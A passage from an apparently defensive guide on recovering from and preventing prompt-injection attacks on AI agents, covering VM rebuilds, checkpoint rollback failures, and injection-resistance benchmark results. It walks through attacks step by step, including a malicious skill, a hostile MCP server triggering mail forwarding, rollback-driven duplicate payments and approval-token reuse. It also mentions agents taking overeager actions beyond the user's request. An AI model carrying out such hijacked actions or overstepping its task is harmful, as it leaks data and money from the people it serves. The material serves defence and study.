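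Destroying a VM can also make an attack harder to investigate. By the time a supplier calls about a strange message, the VM that sent it may have been gone for a week. *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments*, from the automation software company UiPath, describes one way to keep the evidence. The company built a VM that users can create or destroy with a single command and that continuously sends its logs to cloud storage. The credential for sending logs expires within seven days. When it is about to expire, the software blocks access to the agent until the user renews the credential, so nobody can keep using the agent without logging.

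UiPath expects its VMs to be long-lived, even though they are easy to destroy. Most people will probably also keep the VM for an agent they rely on every day. A rebuilt VM isn't always an exact copy of the old one. UiPath's script builds each VM on the user's computer, so a VM created in June may contain newer software than one created in May. UiPath waits a few days before accepting a new version of OpenClaw, in the hope that others will discover a malicious release first. It lists ready-made images as a possible improvement. These would make rebuilds more predictable, but someone would have to keep them updated with security fixes.

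For regular work, a sensible compromise is to replace the VM often and keep a small store of reviewed data outside it. The office manager could let the agent read last month's prices but write new ones to a separate file, which she checks before adding them to the store. The check takes a few minutes after each job and keeps planted text from accumulating. This approach works less well for an agent that learns thousands of small facts, because nobody will review them all. Such an agent needs backups that are kept longer and better records of where each fact came from.

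### What a rehearsal should measure

Written procedures often depend on something nobody has checked, such as a password stored only on the machine to be deleted. The six agencies recommend testing the procedures regularly, and NIST recommends exercises. The office manager could test hers one afternoon a year and run a shorter test whenever she gives the agent a new account.

She can make the test realistic by leaving harmless changes for a colleague to find. For example, she adds a false sentence to the agent's notes, a scheduled task that does nothing, and a rule that forwards mail to her own second address. The colleague then follows the written procedure without her help, as he would have to if the attack came while she was on holiday. Five measurements are worth recording:

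- The time from the first alarm until every old session and token stops working. The colleague should test this by trying them, since a settings page may show a token as revoked before every service refuses it.
- How many of the planted changes he found. If the false sentence is still in the agent's notes after the rebuild, the review step has failed.
- The time until the new agent completes a test job using invented data.
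- The age of the newest backup he would be willing to restore, and how much work it would lose.
- Whether he could tell from the logs which sites the agent had visited, what it had sent and when the changes first appeared.

A fast rebuild can hide a bad result on the other measures. If the colleague has a new agent running in 15 minutes but misses the forwarding rule, the attacker still receives the company's mail. The most useful outcome of a first rehearsal may be a list of accounts that nobody remembered giving the agent. That afternoon, the office manager can close the ones the agent doesn't need, so the next attacker can reach less and she has fewer credentials to revoke.

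## Checkpoints, rollback and actions that cannot be undone

Rebuilding a VM from its base image removes the attacker's changes, but it also removes the agent's unfinished work. Many agent systems can instead save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state at a given moment, and later roll back to one of them. If the office manager's agent spends two hours filling the comparison table and a faulty script then empties it, she can roll back to a checkpoint from ten minutes earlier and lose only ten minutes of work.

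A rollback restores only the state inside the checkpoint's recovery boundary. If the agent emailed the four suppliers during those ten minutes, the emails are still in their inboxes after the rollback. The restored agent may have no record of sending them and could send them again.

### What current systems restore

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and sorted them by recovery boundary.

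| Boundary | Examples | Restores | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, progress through the task, intermediate results, pending steps | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Workspace files | Cline, Hermes | The project's files and, depending on the system, some or all of the conversation | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere on the machine, outside services |
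| Whole machine | E2B | The sandbox's disk and memory, including running programs | Agent software that runs outside the sandbox, outside services |

LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. LangGraph divides a job into steps and saves a checkpoint after each round of them. After a rollback, it reruns the later steps, including their calls to the model and to tools. CrewAI normally saves a checkpoint when a task finishes and doesn't repeat finished tasks. Neither framework restores files. If the fake price calculator had altered the comparison table on disk, a LangGraph rollback would return the conversation to an earlier point but leave the table altered.

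Cline is a programming agent that works inside a code editor. After each file edit or terminal command, it copies the project's files into a version history separate from the project's own. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves files just before it changes them, and its rollback also removes the latest turn of the conversation. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and skips files larger than 10 MB. A busy agent could create 20 checkpoints in an afternoon, so an owner who discovers an attack the next day might have no checkpoint from before it.

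E2B runs sandboxes in the cloud and can save a whole sandbox, including its running programs. This is convenient after a crash because a new sandbox can continue from the same point, but it can be a disadvantage after an attack. If the price calculator was running when E2B saved the snapshot, it will also be running in every sandbox that starts from that snapshot. Starting from a clean base image avoids this problem.

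### How fast rollback has become

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research sandbox that usually rolls back in about two milliseconds. The researchers found that an agent changes, on average, about 12% of its process memory and 0.005% of its files between steps, so DeltaBox saves only those changes.

DeltaBox checkpoints files by freezing the current layer of changes and adding an empty layer on top, so a rollback only has to switch to an older stack of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and starts a new process from that copy when needed. The copy and the new process share memory until one of them changes something. DeltaBox saves each checkpoint while the agent waits for its language model to reply, so the agent doesn't lose time.

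The conference version of the paper, from November 2026, compares DeltaBox with E2B, with another agent sandbox called CubeSandbox, and with the simple method of copying the files back and repeating every command. The mean times were:

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 1.9 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copy files and repeat commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

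Dong and colleagues ran these tests on their own system using recorded programming tasks, so the gap may differ for other work. DeltaBox takes longer, about 9 ms, when it has discarded the frozen process to save memory and must restore from disk.

An owner recovering from an attack gains little from this speed, because E2B's half second is already short compared with the hours she may spend checking accounts. It matters more for agents that try one approach, go back and try another, and Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for this kind of search and for training agents. Fast checkpoints still help recovery somewhat, because the software can save before every step, so a rollback loses less work.

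DeltaBox would be a poor way to remove an attacker. Its checkpoints don't cover the guest's kernel or files outside the task's project folder, so a malicious program that had copied itself elsewhere in the VM could survive a rollback.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, December 2025) describes a prototype that rolls back failed commands automatically. It treats each command as a transaction, which should either finish properly or leave no trace. The software runs harmless commands at once and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the project folder, and if the command ends with an error, it restores the copy. In Yan's own tests, it blocked all 20 forbidden commands and reversed all 20 failed ones. The copying lengthened a software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%, although Yan reports it as 14.5%.

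These results cover failed commands, but an attacker's commands usually succeed. A command that uploads a contract or writes a false note finishes without an error, so Yan's prototype would keep the result and delete the copy needed to undo the local change.

### Rolling back to the same mistake

Rolling back to a checkpoint helps only if the checkpoint predates the problem and the agent then does something different. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated the error.

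The errors also began long before the failures became visible. In most of the sample, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Restoring the last checkpoint before the failure would therefore often have restored the error too. These figures are rough because a language model judged the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often human reviewers would agree with it. The runs were also ordinary failures, not attacks.

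A hijacked agent is likely to have the same problem. If the office manager restores a checkpoint from just before the agent opened the third supplier's page, that page is still next on its list, so she has to block the site first, as she would after a rebuild.

### Five ways a correct rollback can fail

Even if a suitable checkpoint is restored perfectly, the agent can end up in a situation that never existed before. Its saved state comes from the time of the checkpoint, it may also have unsaved state from another time, and the outside world has moved on. Wu and colleagues argue that a safe rollback needs "execution continuity", meaning that the facts an agent carries across a rollback, such as "this file passed the scan" or "the user approved this payment", must still be consistent with each other and with the history that justified them.

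They describe five ways a rollback can break this continuity. An attacker can exploit them without tampering with a checkpoint. The attacker may only need to influence the task and then cause a failure, such as a tool error, that leads the user to roll back.

#### Missing state

A checkpoint may omit state that the agent relies on. In a demonstration on Hermes, the agent removed malware from a software project, scanned the clean files and recorded that they had passed. A rollback then restored the infected files but left the scan result in the conversation, so the agent released the infected project as verified.

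The attacker had supplied a skill for preparing software releases. It instructed the agent to load a file that didn't exist, and recommended Hermes's rollback command if the work was interrupted. The user ran the command. A recent detector for malicious skills didn't flag the skill, understandably, because each instruction looks like reasonable housekeeping.

#### Mismatched state

A checkpoint system may save everything the agent needs but restore parts of it from different times. Suppose a programmer uses Cline to restore a file to its state before a security fix but keeps the later conversation, in which the agent recorded that its tests had passed. The agent may then submit the vulnerable file without testing it again.

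#### A changed outside world

A rollback may restore information that is no longer true. For example, an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and a later rollback restores the old list. The agent then sends confidential documents to the former employee.

Wu and colleagues built an attack on Cline that exploits this weakness. In the attack, a user asks the agent to test mail-forwarding rules on a disposable mailbox. The mail service applies each new rule to whichever mailbox is active. Cline saves a checkpoint just before the agent creates a test rule. The agent then switches to the user's real mailbox for a read-only check, during which a malicious MCP server causes an error.

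The user rolls back the conversation, and the agent creates the rule again. But the rollback does not affect the mail service, so the real mailbox is still active and starts forwarding the user's mail. The malicious server had no permission to change either mailbox.

#### A different result on the second try

Language models and many tools don't always give the same answer twice. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs a random selection of tests on a new program and finds a defect, but the system crashes before saving the result. After the rollback, the agent runs a different selection, misses the defect and releases the program.

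An attacker who can force an agent to roll back repeatedly gets another chance to hijack it each time it rereads a hostile page. If the page has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent at each independent reading, the chance of at least one hijack in 20 readings is about 18%.

#### A forgotten effect

An agent may act on an outside service after a checkpoint, and a rollback to that checkpoint erases its record of the action. For example, it might ask a cloud provider for a new access key and crash before saving the key's name. After the rollback, it asks again and receives a second key. The agent then manages only the second key, while the first stays active and untracked.

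### How often the failures occurred

Wu and colleagues measured these failures on 347 tasks from two public test collections, TerminalBench and AgentBench. The tasks included programming, system administration, database work and a simulated household. They ran each task on five systems, 1,735 runs in all, then rolled each run back to a randomly chosen checkpoint using the system's own restore function. The table shows how many of the 347 runs on each system had each failure at least once.

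| System | Missing state | Mismatched state | Changed outside world | Different result | Forgotten effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

Missing state and different results each affected about two thirds of all runs. E2B avoided missing and mismatched state because its snapshots save files and memory at the same moment. This advantage depends on where the agent software runs. In Claude Cowork, for instance, the agent loop now runs on the host, so a snapshot of the VM alone would restore the files but not the conversation.

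The systems save checkpoints at different times, so the table does not rank their security. CrewAI had no failures from changes in the outside world because its checkpoints came before the agent had relied on anything outside. Restoring such an early checkpoint means repeating more work.

These high counts also reflect a broad definition. Wu and colleagues treated a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its result, so many of the failures would be of no use to an attacker in practice. However, they built attacks on a sample of 30 using a malicious skill, and all 30 worked.

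Forgotten effects occurred in only 40 runs, mainly because few tasks involved an outside service. An agent that sends mail and places orders all day would have many more chances to repeat an action.

One cause of failure is easy to reduce. The researchers found 1,357 references in the agents' saved state, such as "now" or "current state", whose meaning depended on when they were read. After a rollback, these can refer to something else, so the researchers recommend saving specific values. In the supplier comparison, the agent should record "£0.42 per box on 3 June" rather than "the current price".

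### The same payment twice

Banks and other payment services already guard against accidental repeats. The customer's software attaches a unique reference to each payment. If the connection fails and the software resends the request, the bank recognises the reference and doesn't pay twice. This works because an ordinary program repeats the same request, but an agent writes the request afresh after a rollback and may give it a new reference, so the bank could pay twice.

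Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a dishonest payee could exploit this:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob.
2. The software saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
3. The agent creates a unique reference, and the bank makes the payment.
4. The agent asks a confirmation service for a receipt. Bob controls this service, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
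5. The software restores the checkpoint, where the transfer has not yet happened.
6. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference. The bank treats it as a new payment, and Bob has $1,000.

Bob can repeat the crash and collect another $500 each time. The theft would be hard to spot from the bank's records alone, because they would show several valid payments with different references. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output wouldn't reliably prevent the theft, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

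The experiment used Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a rollback produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a rollback did. This is good evidence that restoring the checkpoint caused the duplicates. But the test was small, with one model and no real bank. Ten duplicate payments in ten trials are consistent with a true rate as low as about 69%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

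Duplicate actions also happen without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, including emails sent twice and cards charged repeatedly. None of the frameworks ensured that an outside action happened exactly once.

Changing whether the software records an action before or after performing it doesn't by itself make recovery reliable, because after a failure between the two steps, the agent can't tell from its own record whether the action took place. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and forced a failure between the action and the record. When the software acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because it repeated the action. When the software recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically because it skipped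 an action that had never happened.

#### Approvals that come back

A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token that should work only once. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rolls the agent back to just after it received the token, then tells it to delete a different customer's data.

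Whether a used token works again depends on the service that checks it. Some services check only that the token is genuine, which is still true after its first use. In the test, a service of this kind accepted the old token both times, while one that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. Two attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the rate matters less here because a service that doesn't record which tokens have been used can't detect reuse.

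Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring back a stolen token that the owner had deleted from the agent. This is harmless only if the owner has revoked the token at the service too.

### Making outside actions safer to repeat or reverse

#### A log that doesn't roll back

An effect log records an agent's outside actions and is stored where a rollback can't change it. ACRFence, a proposed program, would sit between the agent and its tools and keep such a log. After a rollback, a small language model would compare each new request with the earlier ones. If the agent tried to make the same payment with a new reference, ACRFence would return the bank's earlier reply without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly chose to start a new line of work.

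Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the proposal, so nobody had measured how well it worked. They acknowledge that the model that makes the comparison could make mistakes or be deceived by an attacker.

For some actions, a developer can avoid this comparison. Ordinary software can create the payment reference from the invoice number before the agent pays. After a rollback, it would produce the same reference, so the bank would recognise the duplicate. The software should also log "started" before the payment and "finished" after it. If the log shows only "started" after a crash, the software should check the payment's status with the bank before doing anything else. This closes the gap that Wu and colleagues found, but only if the bank recognises repeated references and can report whether a payment went through.

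The office manager does something similar by hand when she reconciles external effects during recovery. After a rollback, she should also tell the agent what it has done since the checkpoint.

#### Server-side records of approvals

A service should mark each approval as used when it carries out the action, and keep this record outside the agent's environment. It should also tie each approval to a particular action. An approval to "delete Alice's data" is safer than one to "delete one customer's data", because someone who stole the approval could not use it on another customer, even before its first use.

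The owner usually can't add these checks to somebody else's service. If a supplier's portal accepts old approvals, the office manager's best option is to cancel any outstanding ones before she restores a checkpoint.

#### Delayed sending

Software can delay an agent's actions. Dong and colleagues mention deferred outputs as one way to handle effects that a sandbox can't reverse. In the office manager's case, the agent's emails could wait in an outbox for an hour. If she discovers the hijack within that hour, she can delete them before any supplier sees them.

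The outbox has to be outside the checkpoint. Otherwise, a rollback could return already-sent emails to the outbox, and the software would send them again. The delay before sending must also match how often somebody checks the outbox. A one-hour delay is of little use if that person checks once a day, but a longer delay would make the agent useless for urgent questions.

#### Compensating actions

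A compensating action makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. Refunding a payment and cancelling an order are examples. Yan gives the example of an agent that rents a server and then fails a later check. Restoring the local files doesn't stop the rental, so the software must also send the cloud provider a request to shut the server down.

Someone has to prepare a compensating action for each kind of outside action the agent can take. Ding and colleagues point out that this approach also assumes the system can reconstruct the original state. Only 27 of the works they surveyed offered any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

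Compensation also depends on the effect log. To cancel an order, the agent or its owner needs the order number, which a rollback may have erased. The refund or cancellation should go in the log too, since a crash halfway through could otherwise lead the agent to request it twice.

### Effects with no remedy

Compensation often requires someone outside the company to cooperate. A supplier who received a mistaken payment will probably return it, but an attacker won't. Some effects remain even if everyone cooperates.

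| Effect | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted order | Cancel it | A cancellation charge, or the goods if it is too late |
| Mistaken or fraudulent payment | Request a refund or ask the bank to recover it | The full loss if neither succeeds |
| New access key or account | Revoke or close it | Anything someone did with it in the meantime |
| Deletion in an online service | Restore a backup | The loss of anything that the backup doesn't contain |
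| Misleading email | Send a correction | Decisions the reader has already made |
| Disclosed contract or price | None that removes the reader's knowledge | The disclosure |

A disclosure can never be undone. Neither can a payment if the recipient refuses to return it and the bank can't recover it, or a deletion if no other copy of the data exists. In these cases, restoring a checkpoint lets the agent work again but recovers none of the loss.

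Many other effects are reversible only for a limited time. If the hijacked agent orders 40,000 printed boxes, the office manager can probably cancel the order that morning, but not after the supplier has printed them.

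## Comparison with model training, filters and human approval

A rebuild or rollback cannot repair some losses, so developers have to prevent them, either by stopping the agent from following planted text or by catching the harmful action before it happens. They train models to ignore planted instructions, filter the text agents read, have a second model review proposed actions, and ask the user to confirm the riskiest ones.

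### Training a model to ignore planted text

In adversarial training, an attacker, usually another language model, hides an instruction in a simulated email, page or file, and the model being trained attempts an ordinary task that requires reading it. Training rewards the attacker when the model follows the hidden instruction, and rewards the model when it finishes the user's task without following the instruction. If developers rewarded the model only for resisting the instruction, it could learn to abandon any task that contained something suspicious.

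OpenAI tested GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on an older model, GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a public attack competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, so a low success rate by humans may be weak evidence that a model is secure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that training against GPT-Red raised resistance to indirect injection from 96.23% to 99.79% in an internal test, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also used GPT-Red for the test, so the result may overstate how well Astra resists attackers that use different methods.

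Training on more attacks doesn't always produce a safer model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at three universities used two attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. At worst, the attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

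That difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that its task was already finished. They then built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against models trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because they were known weak spots.

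### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter checks text before the agent acts on it. Google runs classifiers over search results, web pages, emails and files before they reach Gemini's planner, the part that chooses the next step. Anthropic inspects the results of tool calls with what it calls probes. Anthropic says the classifier can be a small, fast model because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning.

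Filters have improved. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 7.6% with Anthropic's original safeguards. Improved safeguards reduced the rate to 1.4%.

When PromptGuard, a detection tool, flags an email or document, it discards the whole thing, including the data the agent needed. Help Net Security reports that under one attack in the university experiment, the agent behind PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. If the tool discarded the third supplier's page, the office manager would have an empty row in her table, which she could fill by telephone. An agent that processes invoices would be much harder to run this way, because an attacker could stop its work by adding a suspicious line to each invoice.

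False alarms are a problem even for an accurate filter because hostile pages are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight in a million. At that rate, a filter that caught every injection but wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms for every eight real ones. If the office manager had to judge each alarm herself, she would soon start ignoring them.

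### Measured injection rates

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who observe how a defence responds and revise their attack until it works. McKerchar reports that human attackers reached a 100% bypass rate, and concludes that a defence should not be judged against a fixed list of known attacks.

Models of that period were also much weaker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

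Since then, developers have trained models against stronger automated attackers, and some now publish attack success rates for repeated attempts. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic later stopped using this benchmark because its models scored too well for the results to tell them apart.

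Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses harder tests. The results below are for models with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before acting.

| Test and model | Successful attempts | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Proven attacks, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Proven attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Programming, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
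| Programming, Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Operating a desktop, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Browsing, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |
| Browsing, Opus 5 with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |

The first test used 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models and were aimed at serious harm, such as data theft or unwanted payments. For the programming test, Gray Swan tuned its attack program, Shade, on earlier models and then ran it against Opus 5. An attacker who tuned Shade on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

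The browsing test is the closest to the supplier comparison. Anthropic ran the model in Cowork and chose scenarios in which the model was certain to see the planted text. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so a successful attack must get past both. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result but is statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios. The 3.70% figure is for the model with no safeguards, a configuration that Cowork never uses.

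These rates depend heavily on who attacks and what counts as an attempt. Opus 4.5 scored 4.7% on Gray Swan's benchmark and 8.0% in Anthropic's browser test, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 0.5% for it in a public competition. The competition's 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the rates include every failed experiment. All 13 models were vulnerable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate at 8.5%.

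Even the ranking of models can reverse from one test to another. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. In Anthropic's test of proven attacks, Sol was the most resistant, with 20.0% of attacks succeeding within 15 attempts, and Luna the least, with 43.9%. In OpenAI's own indirect tests, Luna did best at 2.94% and Sol worst at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives Shade results for another model, urges caution in comparisons because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models.

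Google has published much less. VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison found no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.x, and Google's November description of Gemini's defences gives no success rates. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* does describe how engineers test Chrome's browsing agent in a sandbox with thousands of simulated websites, planting injections in text, images and accessibility labels. A proxy serves the fake sites at the real sites' addresses, because a model may behave differently when a site looks like a test. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

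### From one attempt to repeated exposure

A small chance of failure adds up if an agent encounters many attacks. If each hostile page has a chance *p* of hijacking the agent, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one hijack in *n* hostile pages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1% and 1,000 hostile pages, this gives a risk of about 63%. To keep the risk below 5%, *p* would have to be about 0.005%, twenty times lower.

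The calculation counts only the hostile pages an agent visits. If eight pages in a million are hostile, an agent choosing pages at random would have to open about 125 million to encounter 1,000 hostile ones. An agent that reads a company's public mailbox could encounter 1,000 hostile emails much more easily, because anyone can write to that address and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

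Benchmark attacks also differ from the average hostile page because testers choose strong attacks, make sure the agent sees them and allow many attempts. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in normal use. Most of the crude injections in a public archive would probably succeed less often than the benchmark attacks, but an attacker who finds a new technique might succeed more often.

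Repeated attempts are not independent either. In Anthropic's browsing test, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If the ten attempts on each scenario had been independent, attackers would have broken about 31% of the scenarios, but they broke only 8.5%. The successes, about 48 of 1,290 attempts, all fell in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attacks worked. An older model shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded within 25. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

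This clustering helps the owner only when an attacker keeps trying in the same situation. If each hostile page presents a new, independently drawn situation, the formula still holds with the average rate, however much the danger varies from page to page.

Attacks on different users are also correlated, because attackers copy wording that works and every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A phrase that hijacks one agent could hijack thousands on the same day. A company with 500 agents could therefore go a year with few or no compromises and then have dozens in one afternoon, although the office manager's average risk stays the same.

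### Reviewing actions before they happen

Another safeguard is to check the agent's actions, since a hijacked agent usually has to do something unusual to cause harm. Google uses two such checks in Gemini.

Policy Guardian checks shell commands and file edits inside the sandbox. Fixed rules quickly pass routine operations, while a language model compares ambiguous or risky ones with the user's request and the session history. It also reads any script that a command refers to, whereas a list of forbidden commands would miss the script's contents. Policy Guardian can block the operation, ask the user, or send feedback to the planner so the agent tries a safer method.

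Before the agent changes anything on a website or in a connected application, Action Safety Agent compares the original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the proposed action. If the action would have serious consequences, Gemini asks the user to confirm it, even if she previously chose "Always allow" for that site.

In the supplier scenario, a check like this would compare a request for four prices with an email that sends last year's contract to a stranger, which is an obvious mismatch. It would be less obvious if the office manager had asked the agent to "get the best terms you can", because sending the contract could then look like part of the negotiation. If the session history includes text from the hostile page, the attacker can also address the reviewing model directly.

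Google doesn't publish how often its reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user asked, such as deleting files to make an error disappear. The 17% figure doesn't measure missed injection attacks. That rate could be higher, because attackers try to avoid detection, or lower, because a theft may look more unusual than an overeager action.

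Automatic review avoids the fatigue of human approval, and wrongly blocking four commands in a thousand is tolerable. But a check that can miss one bad action in six is a weak basis for giving an agent access to everything. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

### Asking the user

Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were harmful. The better evidence is that users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew, a problem known as approval fatigue.

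Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. Watching and interrupting can work for a programmer who recognises when the agent goes off track, but it won't catch a password sent out in a single request.

Claude Code's operating-system sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%. Isolation therefore makes approval more useful, as long as the user can judge the remaining requests.

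The office manager can assess "send last year's contract to this address" but not a long shell command. McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person about rare, irreversible ones. He would also require approval for changes to the agent's own tools and permissions, since one careless change affects every later session.

The approval must come from the person, not the agent. If the confirmation is an ordinary button on a screen that the agent controls, a hijacked agent could click it. McKerchar suggests keeping the necessary credential encrypted until the user confirms that particular action with a passkey, for example by using a fingerprint on her phone. The agent then can't fake the approval or reuse an old one, but work stops when the user is unavailable.

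Approval also fails when the attacker has deceived the user. The employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise might well have approved each step.

### Comparison with isolation

On the expected-loss yardstick, these defences mostly complement isolation.

| Defence | Chance of compromise | Damage | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Lower, by an amount that varies between models | Unchanged once a hijack succeeds | Unchanged |
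| Filters on incoming text | Lower | Unchanged if the text gets through | Somewhat lower if an alert identifies the hostile page |
| Automatic review of actions | Unchanged, since it acts after the hijack | Lower when the reviewer recognises the action | Somewhat lower if a blocked action reveals the hijack early |
| User approval | Unchanged for the same reason | Lower when the user recognises the action | Little change |
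| Isolation and dedicated accounts | Unchanged | Limited to what the agent can reach | Much lower |

In the earlier example, confinement reduced the manufacturer's expected loss from about £24,000 a year to £2,400. Without confinement, a model that cuts the chance of a hijack per hostile page from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss to about £2,900. Using both reduces it to about £290.

This calculation makes a good case for relying on better models. The owner doesn't have to configure anything, and a resistant model, unlike a VM, protects the files and accounts the agent needs for its work. Recent progress has been fast. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests, based on the zero rate with auto mode, that the problem may be nearly over for Anthropic's browser products.

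But an owner can't count on the next model being better at resisting attacks. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.93% of the time, while attacks on Mythos 5, a more capable model, succeeded 29.7% of the time. The owner also may not always know which model is running. Anthropic's safety classifiers can pass a request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, where attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time in the same test. With auto mode on, the success rate was 0.08% or lower for all of these models, so in practice the protection depends on keeping the safeguards on.

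The owner also has no practical way to measure *p* for her own agent. But she can check in a minute that last year's contracts are not in the VM, and that stays true when attackers invent a new technique. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI expected prompt injection to persist. Later models have made attacks rarer but have not eliminated them.

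The best choice depends on whether the agent needs the valuable data. The packaging comparison doesn't need it, so confinement removes most of the risk with little downside, and a better model adds only a small gain. An agent that answers supplier emails has to read the mailbox, so isolation can't hide the messages from it. In that case, the office manager should choose a model with a low measured rate of successful attacks, keep the vendor's safeguards on, and approve each outgoing message after checking the recipient and attachments.

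## Comparison with rules that limit what a hijacked agent may do

Action rules, like isolation, assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. They restrict the individual actions an agent may take with the things its virtual machine lets it reach. For example, a rule might let an agent logged in to a supplier's portal request a quotation but not place an order.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

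An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave this combination its name and advises users never to allow all three at once. A single tool can provide all three. For example, one connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public messages from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

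The table applies the three conditions to the packaging comparison.

| Set-up | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday browser profile, with file access | Mailbox, contracts and every open login | Yes | Yes |
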